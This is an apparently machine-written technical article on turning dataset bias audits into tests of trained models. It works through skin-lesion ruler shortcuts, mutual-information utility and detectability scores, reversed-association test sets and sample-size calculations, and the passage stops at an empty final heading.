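# Using dataset bias audits to design tests of trained models

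## What a dataset audit finds and why the model still needs testing

A dataset audit systematically checks a dataset for skews in who or what it contains, how people labelled it and which features occur together. Audits matter because a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules. In training, a program feeds the model examples, often with the right answer (the label) attached, and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to those answers. If the examples lean one way, the finished model may or may not lean the same way. An audit covers only the data, so learning about the model requires testing it, using the audit to decide where to look.

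*Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation for DataEval, a toolkit for checking datasets, explains that a bias is a systematic flaw that pushes the model's decisions in one consistent direction, whereas random mistakes in a large dataset mostly cancel out. Auditors look for biases by comparing attributes, which are any recorded properties of a data item other than its label, such as a patient's sex, the camera that took a picture or the length of an answer.

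Text and images scraped from the web usually come without labels or tidy records of this sort. *SoUnD Framework*, a paper by Díaz, Dev and colleagues for the 2024 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), groups the possible analyses of such data under three questions: who is in the data, what content is in it, and how the two are associated. "Who" covers pronouns, dialects, skin tones and other signs of social identity. "What" covers topics, sexual or violent material, and where the data came from.

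They try the questions out on C4, a web corpus of 356 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It contains just under 50 million female pronouns and about 80 million male ones. The count leaves out nonbinary people because the team could not reliably tell a singular "they" from a plural one. Terms for old age occur about 110,000 times, and the words that most often appear with terms for ageing and the elderly include "dementia", "wrinkles" and "frail". In LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, terms for queer identities often appear with sexual content. Filtering out that content might remove nearly half the occurrences of some of those terms, so correcting one skew could create another.

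### Four kinds of finding

An audit can find that a dataset has too few cases from some group. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) merges 29 public datasets into 1.1 million distinct skin images. Dark skin (types V and VI on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale) makes up 5.8% of the images, against 43.8% in the paper's baseline for dermatology visits worldwide. Children make up 3.0% of the images, against 31.2% in the baseline, probably in part because the archives focus on skin cancer.

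The skin-type figure is an estimate. Hardly any of the images came with a recorded skin type, so the team trained a model to infer it, and that model makes errors. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) handles the same problem in face datasets by including the classifier's error rate in the statistical test that compares groups. A shortage of images from one group suggests that a model may do worse on that group, because it had few examples to train on. Large datasets can also have gaps, since a hundred thousand pictures taken in one place on one afternoon can cover a narrower range than five thousand taken in varied conditions.

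An audit can also find an attribute that tends to accompany one label. For example, clinicians place a small adhesive ruler beside a skin lesion to record its size. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers tend to appear with malignant lesions for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. A model could then use the ruler as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound basis for the decision.

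*Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) reports ruler marks in 3,445 of the 25,331 magnified skin photographs in ISIC 2019, a public collection. At about 14% of images, they are common enough to be a practical concern. The paper also reports 9,187 images with dark corners caused by the optics. The shape of these corners differs between devices, and therefore between clinics, so it can reveal where a picture was taken. Showing that either artifact is associated with a diagnosis requires comparing how often it appears with each diagnosis.

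The labels themselves can be skewed. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) audited SkinCon, a dataset of skin disease photographs in which annotators marked clinical signs as present or absent. Among images of the same disease, the odds that annotators marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. So if they marked redness in half of the light-skin images of a disease, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skin images.

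The cause is unsettled. Redness shows less on dark skin, so the annotators may have missed it. But the same audit found that darkened patches were marked more often on dark skin, and that difference may be partly real, because inflammation leaves such patches more often there. Li and colleagues tried to check the redness labels against captions that other dermatologists had reviewed. The check was inconclusive because it covered only 109 images and those dermatologists, like the annotators, had seen only the photographs. Skewed labels are a particular problem for testing because testers normally score a model's answers against them.

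Finally, an audit can find harmful content. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* identified hundreds of known child sexual abuse images in an open dataset used to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to Unpublished's news item *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025), the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found images of more than 120 victims in another training dataset. Such findings are enough to justify removing the material, but testing is still needed to find out whether a model already trained on the data can produce anything like it.

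### An invented dataset of 1,000 skin images

Small round numbers make the ruler problem easier to follow. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 skin images, 200 of malignant lesions and 800 of benign ones, and an auditor counts the rulers:

| | Ruler visible | No ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Benign | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

A ruler appears in 60% of the malignant images and 20% of the benign ones. Among lesions with a ruler, 43% are malignant, compared with 11% of those without. The ruler therefore helps predict the label (its utility), and a model could probably detect it from the pixels (its detectability).

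A model that used only the ruler, and no information about the lesion, would reach an AUC of 0.70. The AUC is a common measure of how well a classifier ranks cases. It is the probability that a random positive case, here a malignant lesion, gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the model gives every image with a ruler the same high score and every other image the same low one. It ranks a malignant–benign pair correctly when only the malignant image has a ruler, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The two images tie in another 0.44 of pairs, which adds 0.22, so the AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

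The same model classifies 760 of the 1,000 images correctly, fewer than the 800 it would get right by calling every lesion benign. A tester who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the ruler was of no use to a model.

### Why the finding is only a hypothesis about the model

The table does not show that a model trained on these images would use the ruler, since the model might rely only on the lesion's colour and border. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the output of its audit method as hypotheses to follow up by examining the model.

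A ruler's design can affect whether it changes a classifier's output. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars in six manufacturers' designs to images of 130 lesions, 107 of them harmless moles and 23 melanomas. They tested every version on a market-approved melanoma classifier. Without scale bars, the classifier correctly cleared 87.9% of the moles. Two of the designs did not significantly lower that figure. With the other four, it fell to between 0% and 43.9%, so in the worst case the classifier labeled every mole a melanoma. An audit that recorded only whether a ruler was present would have missed this difference between designs.

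A model can also copy a skew in its training data. Li and colleagues trained a model on the SkinCon annotations without giving it the patients' skin type. On images it had not seen, its predictions of redness had an odds ratio of 0.25 between dark and light skin, compared with 0.17 in the annotations. The bias may look weaker in the predictions because the model outputs probabilities, while the annotators gave yes-or-no answers. When the team converted the predictions to yes or no at matching rates, their ratio was also 0.17.

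The model can also enlarge the skew, which researchers call bias amplification. Whether this happens may depend on more than the data and the trained model. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. They kept the trained model fixed and changed only the settings of the procedure that removes the noise. Some settings reduced the dataset's bias in the output and others amplified it.

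Large models also go through more than one round of training. Pretraining uses a very large general dataset such as C4. Post-training then adapts the model to its use, for instance by training it on example conversations or on people's judgements of its answers. Post-training may preserve, reduce or increase a skew from pretraining, and its data can introduce new skews.

Developers sometimes cover up a bias without retraining the model. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe how DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which Biderman and colleagues say left the underlying bias intact. Tests of the product and of the bare model would then give different results, so testers have to record which one they tested. Biderman and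 colleagues also note that findings can change with the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of a training run, so two models trained on the same data may not share a fault.

It is therefore hard to say in advance which skews are most worrying. Díaz and colleagues decline to link any particular data distribution to a fixed harm, partly because training large models costs too much for thorough comparisons. They still think some skews are bad enough to correct without waiting for proof.

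### How an ordinary test can hide the problem

Developers usually check a new model on a held-out test set, made up of examples they put aside before training. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples. It is much less effective at catching models that rely on shortcuts, because the held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so the shortcuts work on them too.

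In the invented hospital, a random fifth of the images would contain about 40 malignant lesions, 24 of them with rulers, and 160 benign lesions, 32 of them with rulers. The ruler-only model would again have an AUC of 0.70 on these images. At a clinic where staff photograph every lesion with a ruler, its AUC would drop to 0.5.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a widely used fake-news dataset whose real articles all come from one news agency and whose fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A classifier given only each article's subject category got a perfect score. After Verma removed the categories, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles, a simple text classifier still scored 0.98 out of 1 on held-out articles (by F1, a measure that combines missed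 cases and false alarms). The remaining signal was house style, spread over so many words that deleting the thousand most predictive ones lowered the score only to 0.93.

On LIAR, an independently built set of fact-checked claims, Verma's three models had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.57. Some of the drop may come from the change of material, since LIAR consists of short statements rather than whole articles, but the models' near-perfect held-out scores did not indicate that any drop would occur.

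The obvious remedy is to test the model on data from another source, which helps only if those data really differ from the training data. Gröger and colleagues found skin datasets with different names and nearly identical contents, and warn that many published "external" tests may in effect be internal. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examined how well outside test sets reveal question-answering models' reliance on shortcuts documented in earlier work. Some of these sets revealed that reliance less well than an ordinary same-source test, partly because the shortcut was present in both datasets. If an audit has identified a shortcut the model might use, a tester can at least check whether that shortcut fails in the new data.

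### Three questions about the model

Suppose the hospital has trained a model and suspects that the ruler influences it. The hospital could ask whether the model behaves unequally, whether the ruler changes the model's output, or whether the training data caused the behaviour. People easily confuse these questions, but each needs its own kind of study.

The hospital can check whether the model behaves unequally by comparing its error rates on benign lesions with and without a ruler. This is a subgroup test, which reports results separately for groups of cases. If the model wrongly flags 30% of the benign lesions with rulers and 8% of the others, it is behaving unequally, and that matters to the patients whatever the cause. The difference does not prove that the rulers cause the extra errors, however. Clinicians measure lesions that worry them, so the benign lesions with rulers may look more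 like cancer.

Testing whether the ruler changes the model's output requires comparing the outputs for the same lesion with and without it. Winkler and colleagues made this comparison, and the ruler changed the output for four of their six designs.

This result does not show whether the training data caused the behaviour. Scale bars may have accompanied melanomas in the more than 150,000 training images, so that the classifier learned the association. Or those four designs may have been so rare in the training images that the classifier handled them poorly. The first problem would require breaking the association, and the second would require adding more pictures with bars. The direct way to find out is data ablation, which means retraining the model on changed data and comparing the two versions. This takes the original training data and the money for another training run, and a hospital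 that bought its classifier from a manufacturer will usually have neither.

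## Ranking findings by the risk that a model will learn them

A hospital may record dozens of attributes for each image, such as the clinic, the camera, the year, and the patient's age and sex. Most of these will differ at least slightly between malignant and benign cases, and few teams have time to build a good test for each one. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to decide which to test first. It scores each attribute on utility, meaning how much the attribute tells you about the label, and on detectability, meaning how well a model could read the attribute from its input.

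A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute is correlated with the label and detectable in the input. An image classifier cannot use a billing code, even if it closely tracks the diagnosis, when nothing in the image reveals the code. A visible clinic logo doesn't help the classifier if it appears equally often on malignant and benign images. The attributes to test first are those that are strongly correlated with the diagnosis and easy to detect in the image, but have no medical bearing on the diagnosis.

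Drenkow and colleagues extended the method from images to text and tables and named the result G-AUDIT. According to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), the journal npj Digital Medicine has published the work.

### Calculating utility

Both methods measure utility as mutual information, the average amount by which learning the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

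MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here A is the attribute, Y is the label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has zero. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known.

In the invented set of 1,000 skin images, 20% of the lesions are malignant. The uncertainty about the label is therefore

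H(Y) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.722 bits.

Among the 280 images with a ruler, 120 are malignant. That is close to an even split, so the uncertainty is high, at 0.985 bits. Among the 720 images without a ruler, only 80 are malignant, and the uncertainty is 0.503 bits. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

H(Y|A) = 0.28 × 0.985 + 0.72 × 0.503 ≈ 0.638 bits.

The ruler's utility is the difference, 0.722 − 0.638, or about 0.084 bits. Knowing whether an image contains a ruler removes about 12% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. (Seeing a ruler actually makes the diagnosis less certain than before. The gain comes from the larger group without one.)

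Utility reaches its maximum, H(Y), when the attribute fully determines the label. This can happen in real data. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical images, cites a case in which scanner identity predicted hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy.

Raw mutual information can be misleading when an attribute has many values. If every image has its own file number, the file number determines the label exactly and scores the full 0.722 bits, but it wouldn't help predict the label of a new image. Pavlak's and Drenkow's teams therefore adjust for the information expected by chance and rescale the result. An adjusted score near 0 means the association is no stronger than chance would produce, and a score of 1 means the attribute and label match completely.

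Calculating utility takes little compute because it needs only the labels and the recorded attributes, so there is no need to train a model or open the images.

### Calculating detectability

The audit trains a separate model solely to predict an attribute from the input, because people can't reliably tell by looking at the images which attributes a model could detect. Pavlak and colleagues cite earlier work by Gichoya and colleagues, in which models predicted patients' race from medical images that nobody expected to contain that information.

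An auditor divides the dataset into several equal parts, typically three. With three parts, the auditor trains the attribute predictor on two, uses it to predict the attribute for every image in the third, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. This procedure, called cross-validation, is used because a single model trained on all the images could memorise which ones had rulers. Instead, each image's prediction comes from a model that was not trained on it. The auditor then pools the predictions, written Â, and measures how much information they share with the recorded attribute A.

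This comparison can mislead when the attribute and the label are associated. Suppose the hospital's records note which lesions had a ruler, but staff cropped every ruler out of the pictures. A model that perfectly separates malignant from benign lesions could still predict "ruler" for every malignant lesion, because 60% of them had one, and "no ruler" for every benign one. Its AUC for predicting rulers would be about 0.66, even though none of the images show one. The auditor might then conclude that the ruler was visible and spend weeks testing it.

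To avoid this mistake, Pavlak and colleagues hold the label fixed. They measure how well the predictions match the attribute among images with the same diagnosis, using conditional mutual information:

CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

Among malignant lesions alone, recognising malignancy doesn't help predict which ones had a ruler, so the cropped-out ruler would score zero. Drenkow and colleagues control for the label earlier, by training one attribute predictor on the malignant images and another on the benign ones.

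Even an undetectable attribute will rarely score exactly zero in a finite dataset. Pavlak and colleagues therefore compare each attribute's score with its scores on shuffled copies of the data. To make each copy, they swap attribute values between similar cases, so that any remaining match between attribute and prediction is accidental. They count an attribute as detectable if its real score is higher than at least 95% of its shuffled scores.

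Holding the label fixed can hide a detectable attribute when the attribute and the label nearly coincide. If every malignant image had a ruler and no benign image did, rulers would not vary within either diagnosis, so the conditional mutual information would be zero however visible the rulers were. A low conditional score is therefore not reassuring when utility is very high.

### When the label should not be held fixed

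Controlling for the label makes sense for skin images because the disease affects how the lesion looks. In other tasks, the inputs influence the label. For example, a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die uses measurements and treatments that come before the outcome and may contribute to it. Controlling for the outcome can then create an association that does not otherwise exist.

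Drenkow and colleagues illustrate this with two causes of death, injury and disease. In a simplified version, either condition is always fatal, and of 400 patients, 100 have only an injury, 100 have only a disease, 100 have both and 100 have neither. Injury and disease are unrelated in the whole group, since half of the injured patients have the disease and so do half of the others. Among the 300 who die, however, all of the patients without an injury have the disease, compared with half of those with one. A predictor given only information about disease could therefore guess better than chance which of the dead had been injured, and the audit would wrongly report that injury was detectable from that information.

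Statisticians call an outcome with two such causes a collider. When the input determines the label, G-AUDIT leaves the label out and measures the match between attribute and prediction directly. Someone has to decide which situation applies, usually from knowledge of how the data arose. If the causal direction is unclear, an auditor can calculate detectability both ways. Drenkow and colleagues did so for a set of clinical notes and found fairly small differences between the two results.

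### Experiments with planted artifacts

To test whether the scores are informative about a trained model, Pavlak and colleagues needed attributes whose visibility and association with the diagnosis they already knew. They created their own using HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 magnified skin photographs from two sites. They removed repeated images of the same lesion, leaving 7,387 images, and trained models to distinguish malignant from benign lesions.

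In the first experiment, they applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves visible blocks and blurring, to 1,000 images. They created several versions of the dataset in which the compressed images were increasingly likely to be malignant. They then tested each model on a worst-case set in which every benign image was compressed and no malignant image was. (Testers can easily produce such a set with a planted artifact, but may have to search for suitable cases when the attribute is real.) The models' AUC fell rapidly as utility rose, eventually below chance.

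The team next tested an "invisible artifact", a column they added to the records without changing the images. They filled it at random, but with varying degrees of association with the diagnosis. When the association was reasonably strong, models trained to predict the column from the images scored well above chance, even though the images contained no artifact. Once the team held the diagnosis fixed, every confidence interval for detectability included zero.

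A correction that removes false findings might also remove real ones, so the team added random noise to images in smaller and smaller amounts, down to levels people could not notice. At a noise level of 0.05, the attribute predictor still identified the noisy images perfectly. At 0.01 its AUC was 0.71, and the noise was still detectable according to the shuffling test. At 0.001 the AUC was 0.53, little better than guessing, and the noise was no longer detectable by that test.

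The most informative experiment tested 36 combinations of artifact type and strength of association. For each, the team measured how much lower a model's AUC was on the worst-case test set than on a test set with the same association as the training data. The audit detected the artifact in 32 combinations. The four it missed all involved very light JPEG compression, which made practically no difference to the trained models, changing the AUC by an average of 0.0003.

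Greater utility generally went with a larger drop. Among artifacts with equal utility, detectability helped to predict which would cause the larger drop. Pavlak and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Tau ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 at the five levels of utility above zero. Leaving ties aside, this means the more detectable artifact caused the larger drop in roughly 86% to 90% of pairs. The team therefore ranks attributes by utility first, then uses detectability to separate those with similar utility. Comparing detectability across very different levels of utility is less reliable, because the conditional score tends to fall as utility rises.

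These results come from one collection of images, and the team added the artifacts independently of the rest of each image. In real images, a ruler often appears with a particular clinic, camera and kind of patient. But studies of other data also support the importance of utility. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) found that image classifiers trained with stronger links between JPEG settings and labels were more sensitive to image metadata, including camera and processing settings other than the one linked to the labels. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, researchers removed selected chest X-rays from a training set until patients with fluid around the lungs were on average 11.2 years older than those without it, up from about three. Models trained on the altered set encoded age more strongly.

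A signal that can be detected in the data does not always influence the model. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) examined synthetic data for post-training in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. A classifier found a statistically real signal of authenticity in the data, but the study found no measurable sign that the trained model relied on it. The paper recommends following a low-compute screen with an experiment on the model, if enough compute is available, before changing the data to remove the signal.

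A screen can also make the opposite error and understate the risk. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (2026) studied systems that are supposed to answer questions from attached evidence. In a synthetic version of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, a simple rule using only the metadata achieved 64% of the full system's accuracy. This screen gave little sign that the system was ignoring the evidence, but when the paper's audit replaced each question's evidence with another question's, the system's accuracy did not change at all.

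### Rankings in skin images, clinical notes and hospital records

Pavlak and colleagues also applied their audit to the attributes that HAM10000 already had and found all of them detectable. They ranked image source as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and purple ink, which clinicians use to mark the skin. They believed they were the first to document image source as a possible shortcut in this dataset.

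ICT&health describes how such a problem can arise when a dataset combines images from two clinics. One mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer and the other was a general dermatology practice, so their cancer rates differed. The clinics also used different cameras, and one regularly put rulers in its pictures. A model could learn to recognise the clinic from the camera or the rulers, then use the clinic to guess the diagnosis.

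Drenkow and colleagues found a similar pattern in ISIC 2019, the larger skin collection in which Wegley and colleagues counted ruler marks:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

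The year, image height and image width rank well above the patient characteristics that an audit for discrimination would normally start with. None of the three is related to cancer, but they can reveal which camera or clinic produced the image. It is surprising that height and width were so detectable, because the team had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit. Some trace of the original format or equipment evidently remained.

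The table also shows why the method uses mutual information instead of an ordinary prediction score such as F1. The attribute predictor had a higher F1 for sex (0.736) than for image width (0.510). But sex has only two categories, so even guessing does fairly well, whereas the team divided width into more ranges. Mutual information accounts for the number and size of the categories, and it ranks width far above sex.

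The clinical dataset contains 5,201 short passages from Johns Hopkins Medicine notes, for studying stigmatising language. Each passage surrounds a word that may or may not express doubt or disapproval. "Claims", for example, can cast doubt on what a patient said or refer to insurance paperwork. Models had to tell these uses apart in three tasks, covering the patient's credibility, compliance with medical advice, and appearance or demeanour. For compliance and appearance, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex, so a model might learn to recognise, say, a surgical note and adjust its answer. Sex in the credibility task was the most detectable attribute across all three tasks, but every attribute had fairly low utility for credibility.

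For tables, the team used 34,386 patient records from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care dataset, and predicted which patients would die. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. For example, a missing temperature appeared in the table as a negative number, which any model can pick out. A missing value may reflect how a ward orders tests as much as how ill the patient is, so a model that relies on it could fail in a hospital with different routines. The use of ventilators and of drugs that support blood pressure was also highly detectable.

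Drenkow and colleagues also used the intensive-care data to check the detectability scores. They took a trained mortality model, froze everything except its final layer, and retrained that layer to predict each attribute. If the retrained layer can predict an attribute, the model's internal representation contains it, although the model may not use it for its predictions. Attributes with higher detectability were generally easier to recover this way, with a rank correlation between 0.75 and 0.92, depending on which of six kinds of model served as the attribute predictor. Because the results varied between kinds, the team suggests using several.

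### Estimating the worst-case loss of performance

Utility has no general threshold above which an attribute becomes dangerous, and scores are not easy to compare between datasets. A score of 0.05 also looks negligible on a scale that runs to 1. Drenkow and colleagues therefore offer an optional calibration that translates utility into a possible drop in AUC.

They insert an artificial attribute that a model cannot fail to detect: a watermark in a fixed position for images, an extra token for text, or an extra column for a table. At first, every malignant image has the watermark and no benign image does. They then add it to some benign images and remove it from some malignant ones, chosen at random. The watermark's utility falls as they change more images, up to half. They train a new model at each level of utility.

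Each model is tested twice. In the first test, the watermark has the same association with the diagnosis as in training. In the second, the association is completely reversed, so every benign image has a watermark and no malignant image does. The difference between the two AUCs shows how much AUC can drop when a model relies on an attribute with that utility. The auditor plots these drops against utility and uses the curve to find the drop that corresponds to each real attribute's utility.

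The leading attributes in ISIC 2019 had a utility of about 0.05 and an estimated worst-case drop in AUC of about 0.2. A drop of 0.2 would lower a model's AUC from 0.9 to 0.7, so the model would rank a malignant lesion below a benign one in 30% of pairs instead of 10%. Some attributes in the intensive-care data could also cause drops of up to 0.2.

This figure is useful for setting priorities, but it would usually be too pessimistic as a forecast. Real attributes may be harder to detect than a watermark, and few clinics would put rulers beside all their benign lesions and none of their malignant ones. Under that condition, the AUC of the invented ruler-only model would fall from 0.70 to 0, because it would rank every pair wrongly. Drenkow and colleagues call their estimate an approximate upper bound, but it covers only one attribute at a time. A model that relied on several shortcuts could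 lose more if they all failed together.

### Limits of the ranking

The method can rank only attributes that someone has recorded. The G-AUDIT analysis of ISIC 2019 covers the seven attributes in the table, which do not include the presence of a ruler, although the collection contains thousands of ruler marks. The analysis also excluded images with any missing attribute value, so the ranking describes the better-documented part of the dataset. A recorded attribute may also be too coarse. For example, "ruler present" would not single out the scale bars that Winkler and colleagues tested.

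The scores also don't measure whether an attribute is a legitimate basis for the decision. Age has some utility in the skin data, but a dermatologist would also consider it, since the risk of skin cancer rises with age. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and location on the body out of their order of concern for this reason. Ventilator use is harder to classify because it is a sign of severe illness, which is relevant to the risk of death, but also depends on a hospital's equipment and practices. Someone with medical expertise has to make that judgement, and reasonable experts may disagree.

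Considering attributes one at a time can also hide a shortcut. Imagine two clinics of equal size, each with as many malignant lesions as benign ones. The first photographs malignant lesions with camera A and benign ones with camera B, and the second does the reverse. Neither the clinic nor the camera alone gives any information about the diagnosis, so both have zero utility, but together they reveal it every time. An auditor could score pairs of attributes, but 40 attributes make 780 pairs, and many combinations would have too few cases for a reliable estimate.

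Conversely, overlapping attributes can make one finding look like several. In ISIC 2019, year, height and width may all indicate the same few cameras, in which case the top three findings are one. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), which locates the image regions involved in shortcuts, also handles one sensitive attribute at a time. It suggests running the analysis for each candidate attribute and comparing the regions to see whether the attributes share a shortcut.

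An attribute with no utility can still identify a group for which the model works badly. Suppose a dataset has 950 images of light skin and 50 of dark skin, and a fifth of the lesions in each group are malignant. Skin colour then has a utility of zero. But the model has only ten examples of malignant lesions on dark skin to learn from, and may miss many such lesions in new images. In ISIC 2019, too, skin colour's utility of zero means only that it did not help to predict the diagnosis.

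Unequal errors can also arise through another attribute. Drenkow and colleagues note that the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in the clinical notes were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore treat patients differently by sex or race even if it encoded neither. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues examine how readily a model can learn from each subgroup's data in healthcare datasets. A tester who relies on utility and detectability should separately add tests for small or historically underserved groups, whatever their scores.

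## Choosing test cases and controls

A ranking gives the hospital a short list of attributes that a model might use as shortcuts, and each one then needs a test that could prove the suspicion wrong. Testers should write the test down before they run the model. Once they have seen the results, they can nearly always find some group on which the model does badly, or an excuse for a gap they did not expect. For the ruler in the invented skin images, the specification might look like this:

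| Item | Ruler test |
|---|---|
| Suspected behaviour | A visible ruler raises the model's cancer score, so the model misses more malignant lesions without a ruler and wrongly flags more benign lesions with one |
| Population | Lesions photographed at this hospital, one image per lesion, none from the training set |
| Cases | 100 images for each combination of diagnosis and ruler |
| Measure | The share of malignant lesions that the model detects and the share of benign lesions that it wrongly flags, at the score threshold the hospital will use |
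| Difference that matters | 15 percentage points between images with and without a ruler |
| Refuting result | For both measures, the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies below 15 points |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't refute the suspicion, because a small test rarely finds one. If the model detects 90% of malignant lesions in each group of 100, the interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +8 points, which rules out a gap of 15. If the interval includes both zero and 15, the result is inconclusive and the hospital needs more images.

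Choosing 15 points is a clinical judgement. A dermatologist might reasonably object to a gap of five points, but detecting a gap that small takes far more cases.

### How many images each cell needs

The images fall into four groups, based on diagnosis and whether a ruler is present. In a random fifth of the hospital's images, there are only 24 malignant lesions with a ruler and 16 without.

Say the model detects 22 of the 24 malignant lesions with a ruler (92%) and 12 of the 16 without (75%). The size of this gap is uncertain because the 95% interval around the 75% runs from roughly 51% to 90%, using Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual textbook formula.

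The chance that a test will detect a real difference is its power, and testers commonly aim for 80%. For two equal groups with true detection rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling 75% from 90% takes about 100 cases per cell, and telling 85% from 90% takes nearly 700. With 24 and 16 cases, the hospital would detect the larger difference at best about one time in four.

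The hospital's dataset has only 80 malignant images without a ruler. A random test set would need about 1,250 new images to include 100 of this kind, whereas collecting 100 images for each cell takes only 400 in all. The resulting set doesn't have the hospital's natural mix of cases, so a tester who also wants the overall accuracy has to weight each cell's result by its real share (12%, 8%, 16% and 64%).

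Every test image also needs a record of the attribute. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to mark the relevant subsets of the test set and include the metadata needed to identify them. Otherwise, the largest subsets dominate the overall score.

A high overall score can hide weaker performance on a subgroup of cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 that detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from about 76% to 96%.

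Rarity does not reliably predict which cells will do badly, though. In a second dataset, of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, metal hardware accounted for 11% of the abnormal cases, and the model recognised it very well (AUC 0.98). Degenerative joint disease accounted for 43%, but the model recognised it much less well (AUC 0.76). Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of such cases were originally labelled abnormal.

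### Reversing the association

Relying on the ruler gives the wrong diagnosis in two of the four cells, malignant lesions without a ruler and benign lesions with one. A test set containing only these two cells is a reversed-association test set, like the worst-case sets that Pavlak's and Drenkow's teams used. On it, the ruler-only model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0. A milder version swaps the two ruler frequencies, so that 20% of malignant images and 60% of benign ones have a ruler. The same model's AUC on that set is 0.30.

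A real model will probably use the lesion as well. Imagine one whose score for a lesion's appearance is, on average, 1.8 standard deviations higher for malignant lesions, with normally distributed scores in both groups. A visible ruler adds another 1.0. Compare it with a model that reads the lesion equally well and ignores the ruler:

| Test images | AUC, ruler raises the score | AUC, ruler ignored |
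|---|---|---|
| Hospital's original mix | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Clinic that measures every lesion | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reversed association | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The model with the shortcut looks slightly better on the original mix, but the reversed set reveals the shortcut. Like the worst-case drops in the watermark calibration, the reversed-set result of 0.71 does not predict performance in use. The reversed set is a diagnostic tool, so its result belongs alongside the result on the original mix and should not replace it.

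The middle row can also mislead. In a clinic that measures every lesion, the ruler raises every score equally, which leaves the ranking and therefore the AUC unchanged, but the effect at a fixed threshold is large. If the hospital had set the threshold so that the model wrongly flagged 7% of benign lesions without a ruler, the model would wrongly flag 31% of those with one. The specification above therefore measures errors at the working threshold.

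Clinicians chose which lesions to measure, so in a reversed set drawn from real cases, the malignant lesions may look unusually harmless and the benign ones unusually suspicious. A model that ignored rulers could then do worse on the reversed set and make exactly the errors described in the specification. The hospital could have dermatologists rate how suspicious each lesion looks with the ruler cropped out, then compare the model's results on lesions with similar ratings. This matching helps only to the extent that the ratings capture what makes a lesion hard to classify.

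### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

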